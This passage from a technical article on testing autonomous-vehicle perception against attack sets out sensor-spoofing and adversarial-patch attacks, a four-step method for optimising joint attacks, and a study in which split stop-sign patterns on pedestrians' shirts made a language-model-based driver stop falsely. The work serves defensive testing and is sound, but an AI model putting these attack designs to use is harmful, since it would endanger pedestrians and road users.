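| One object that deceives all three sensors | No correct channel remains | Pedestrian |
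| A screen that makes the detector switch between two classes | The tracker keeps starting again with a new object | Pedestrian |
| A delay in one sensor's data | Two channels place her too far apart for the vote to match them | Pedestrian |
| A false satellite position | The predictor expects other road users to enter the car's path | Both |
| False objects beside the lane | The planner stops although the lane is clear | Phantom braking, if it stops hard |
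| A false radio message and matching LiDAR points | The planner wrongly counts the message as a second channel | Phantom braking |

Zhang, Luo and colleagues tried three such attacks on recorded driving data. When they switched a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second, the tracker discarded the car's history and the predictor stopped forecasting its path. When they delayed the LiDAR data by one second, a fusion network missed a vehicle 10 m ahead. In the third attack, an error of less than 1 m in the car's own position made another vehicle appear likely to accelerate towards it. They inserted these errors directly into the data, so the experiments don't show how easily someone could cause them on the road.

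Fifteen experts also checked graphs of attacks that they had published or knew well. At least 90 percent rated the graphs correct or largely correct on each measure of accuracy, but only 53 percent approved of how the graphs represent uncertainty. Engineers can use a graph to decide what to test, but not to calculate how often an attack will succeed.

### The joint-attack test

Testers can work through the allocation in four steps:

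1. **Attack each safeguard alone.** Testers should know how it works and design new attacks for it. Tramèr and colleagues recommend using published attacks only as a sanity check, because a weak defence can still stop one particular attack. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) shows how misleading old attacks can be. None of the earlier attacks it tested made a simulated car stop for a false stop sign, but its new attack did so in every trial.
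2. **Attack the rest with that safeguard already defeated.** For the pedestrian goal, testers delete her from one channel's output and then try to hide her from the others. For phantom braking, they insert a false pedestrian into one channel and try to make a second channel agree. Three channels and two goals make six series of tests.
3. **Attack everything together.** Testers start from the attacks that came closest in step 2 and optimise them with a joint objective that has a term for each safeguard. Where gradients are unavailable, they can search over the position, size and timing of the attack. They should also try to build it as one device or object.
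4. **Measure what the car does.** In closed loop, they record the speed at any contact with the pedestrian and the speed lost in braking above 0.15 g. They should check both goals for every attack, since an attack meant to hide a person may also create a phantom object.

Step 2 also shows which safeguards have no backup. If the vote or the planner fails completely, no other safeguard can stop the car for the pedestrian. Those two therefore need the full integrity level of the goals, and their designers should keep them simple.

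Testing the parts separately can miss an attack. Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe a patch that has no effect on a detector until sound waves disturb the camera's stabiliser, so a tester who tried only the patch would conclude that the detector was safe.

Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Deception*, tested a joint attack in closed loop. They hid a stop-sign pattern in a picture of a red flower and printed half on each of two pedestrians' T-shirts. In a simulator, the pedestrians walked beside a car driven by SimLingo, a driving system that uses a language model. The researchers had removed the stop sign from the junction ahead and counted how often the car stopped for a sign that wasn't there:

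| What the pedestrians wore while walking | Full stops in 10 runs |
|---|---|
| Both halves of the pattern | 5 |
| Left half only | 3 |
| Right half only | 2 |
| Both halves of the flower, without the hidden pattern | 3 |
| Plain T-shirts | 1 |
| Whole pattern on a single pedestrian | 0 |

None of the attacks worked when the pedestrians stood still. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues conclude that the attack needs coordination and movement. The table supports the idea that tests with one pedestrian can miss the problem, but it is weak evidence for the hidden pattern itself. With ten runs each, the differences between five stops and three, and between five and one, could easily be chance. To distinguish true rates of 50 and 30 percent reliably, testers would need about 90 runs of each. Every test also needs harmless versions of the attack, which this study included, because otherwise testers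 may blame the attacker for stops that the car makes anyway.

### What recordings, simulation and track tests can show

Recorded drives contain real sensor noise and real streets, so they suit tests of the detectors, trackers and vote. They can't show the rest of an approach once the car reacts differently from the recorded one. If the car brakes at 6 m/s² where the recorded car held its speed, after two seconds it is 12 m behind its recorded position, and the images no longer match what its camera would see. *AD²* (2026) therefore calls tests on recordings insufficient for a complete driving system. The platform in *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) avoids this problem by generating new images as the simulated car moves. Testers who use such a platform for patches must check that the generated images preserve the printed pattern.

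Simulation is the only practical way to run thousands of dangerous approaches. The six series from step 2, at 299 approaches each, total 1,794 approaches, or about two hours of simulated driving. If each approach on a track took five minutes to set up, setup alone would take about 150 hours, not counting the search for the worst attack. Testers can also add a following car to the simulation to see whether phantom braking causes a rear-end collision. *SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduces PASS, a platform for testing attacks on a whole simulated vehicle.

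Simulators are much less reliable for judging whether a physical attack works. Khan and colleagues point out that common driving simulators have no built-in way to add physical attacks under realistic conditions. To simulate LiDAR spoofing, for instance, the software has to model pulse timing, beam spread and the sensor's internal processing. An infrared attack on a camera also depends on the weather and on when the sensor saturates.

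On a test track, engineers can use real patches, lasers and radio transmitters to attack a vehicle's detection of a dummy pedestrian. They should first measure which frames each attack spoils, then use those patterns in the simulator. After the simulator has found the worst cases, they can repeat a few on the track. If the track and simulator results disagree, they should correct the simulator before relying on its other results.

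Manufacturers will soon need these kinds of evidence anyway. A UN body adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026, and they take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). Manufacturers must demonstrate safety through simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and virtual test tools must meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). The draft rules made the safety case central (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The allocation and its test results could form the part of that argument covering attacks on perception.

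### Signs of an unsound allocation

A reviewer can find several common mistakes without running a test:

- **The allocation multiplies failure probabilities without a dependency analysis.** In the example car, the LiDAR and radar channels share a clock and a tracking program, so a fault in either could make both miss the pedestrian.
- **One attack channel reaches several rows that are supposed to back each other up.** Strong light, for example, appears in both the camera and LiDAR rows, and losing both leaves too few channels for the vote.
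- **The tests use only attacks on the network.** Such attacks say little about the tracker, the vote or the planner. Zhang, Luo and colleagues found that researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation against sensor fusion. Even tests of fusion are incomplete if they attack only one sensor at a time, as Zhou and colleagues did.
- **The allocation claims a gain on one goal and gives no figure for the other.** The sign memory that Wang, Xie and colleagues studied would look like a pure gain if its supplier reported only attacks that hide signs.

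### Changes that reopen the allocation

A small software update can make a new attack possible. Zhang, Luo and colleagues note that Apollo may not predict the movement of nearly stationary objects. If it doesn't, the cardboard attack on a parked car would fail, because it depends on such a prediction. An update that made Apollo predict the paths of parked cars might allow the attack to work, even with the same sensors and detector.

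| Change | Why it matters | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A new LiDAR or radar model | Different spoofing signals may work on it | Tests of that channel, alone and combined with each of the others |
| A retrained detector | Old attacks may stop working and new ones may start | The search for new attacks on that channel, then all joint attacks |
| New tracker, predictor or planner settings | The same detection error may have a different effect on the car | Closed-loop tests for both goals |
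| A part or supplier that two channels now share | One fault or attack may defeat both | The dependency analysis and the affected joint attacks |
| A higher speed, or driving in rain or at night | The car has less time, and some sensors work less well | Every row, starting with the required distances |
| A newly published attack or cheaper equipment | An attack that seemed impractical may become easy | Every row the attack reaches |

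Replacing a sensor with a better one also requires new tests. According to Zhang, Luo and colleagues, newer LiDARs randomise the timing of their pulses or mark them with a "fingerprint" to resist spoofing, but researchers have already attacked some of these designs.

The allocation can become outdated even if nobody changes the car. Khan and colleagues found no studies of attacks that gradually degrade perception, such as malware that slowly corrupts a LiDAR's calibration. Manufacturers should therefore repeat some of the tests on cars that have been in use for years.

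The new UN rules also require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles after sale and to fit them with storage for safety-relevant data, UN News reports. Engineers could search that data for signs of attacks. If several cars brake for no apparent reason at the same place, someone should inspect the site for a picture, a lamp or a transmitter, and add whatever they find to the list of attacks.
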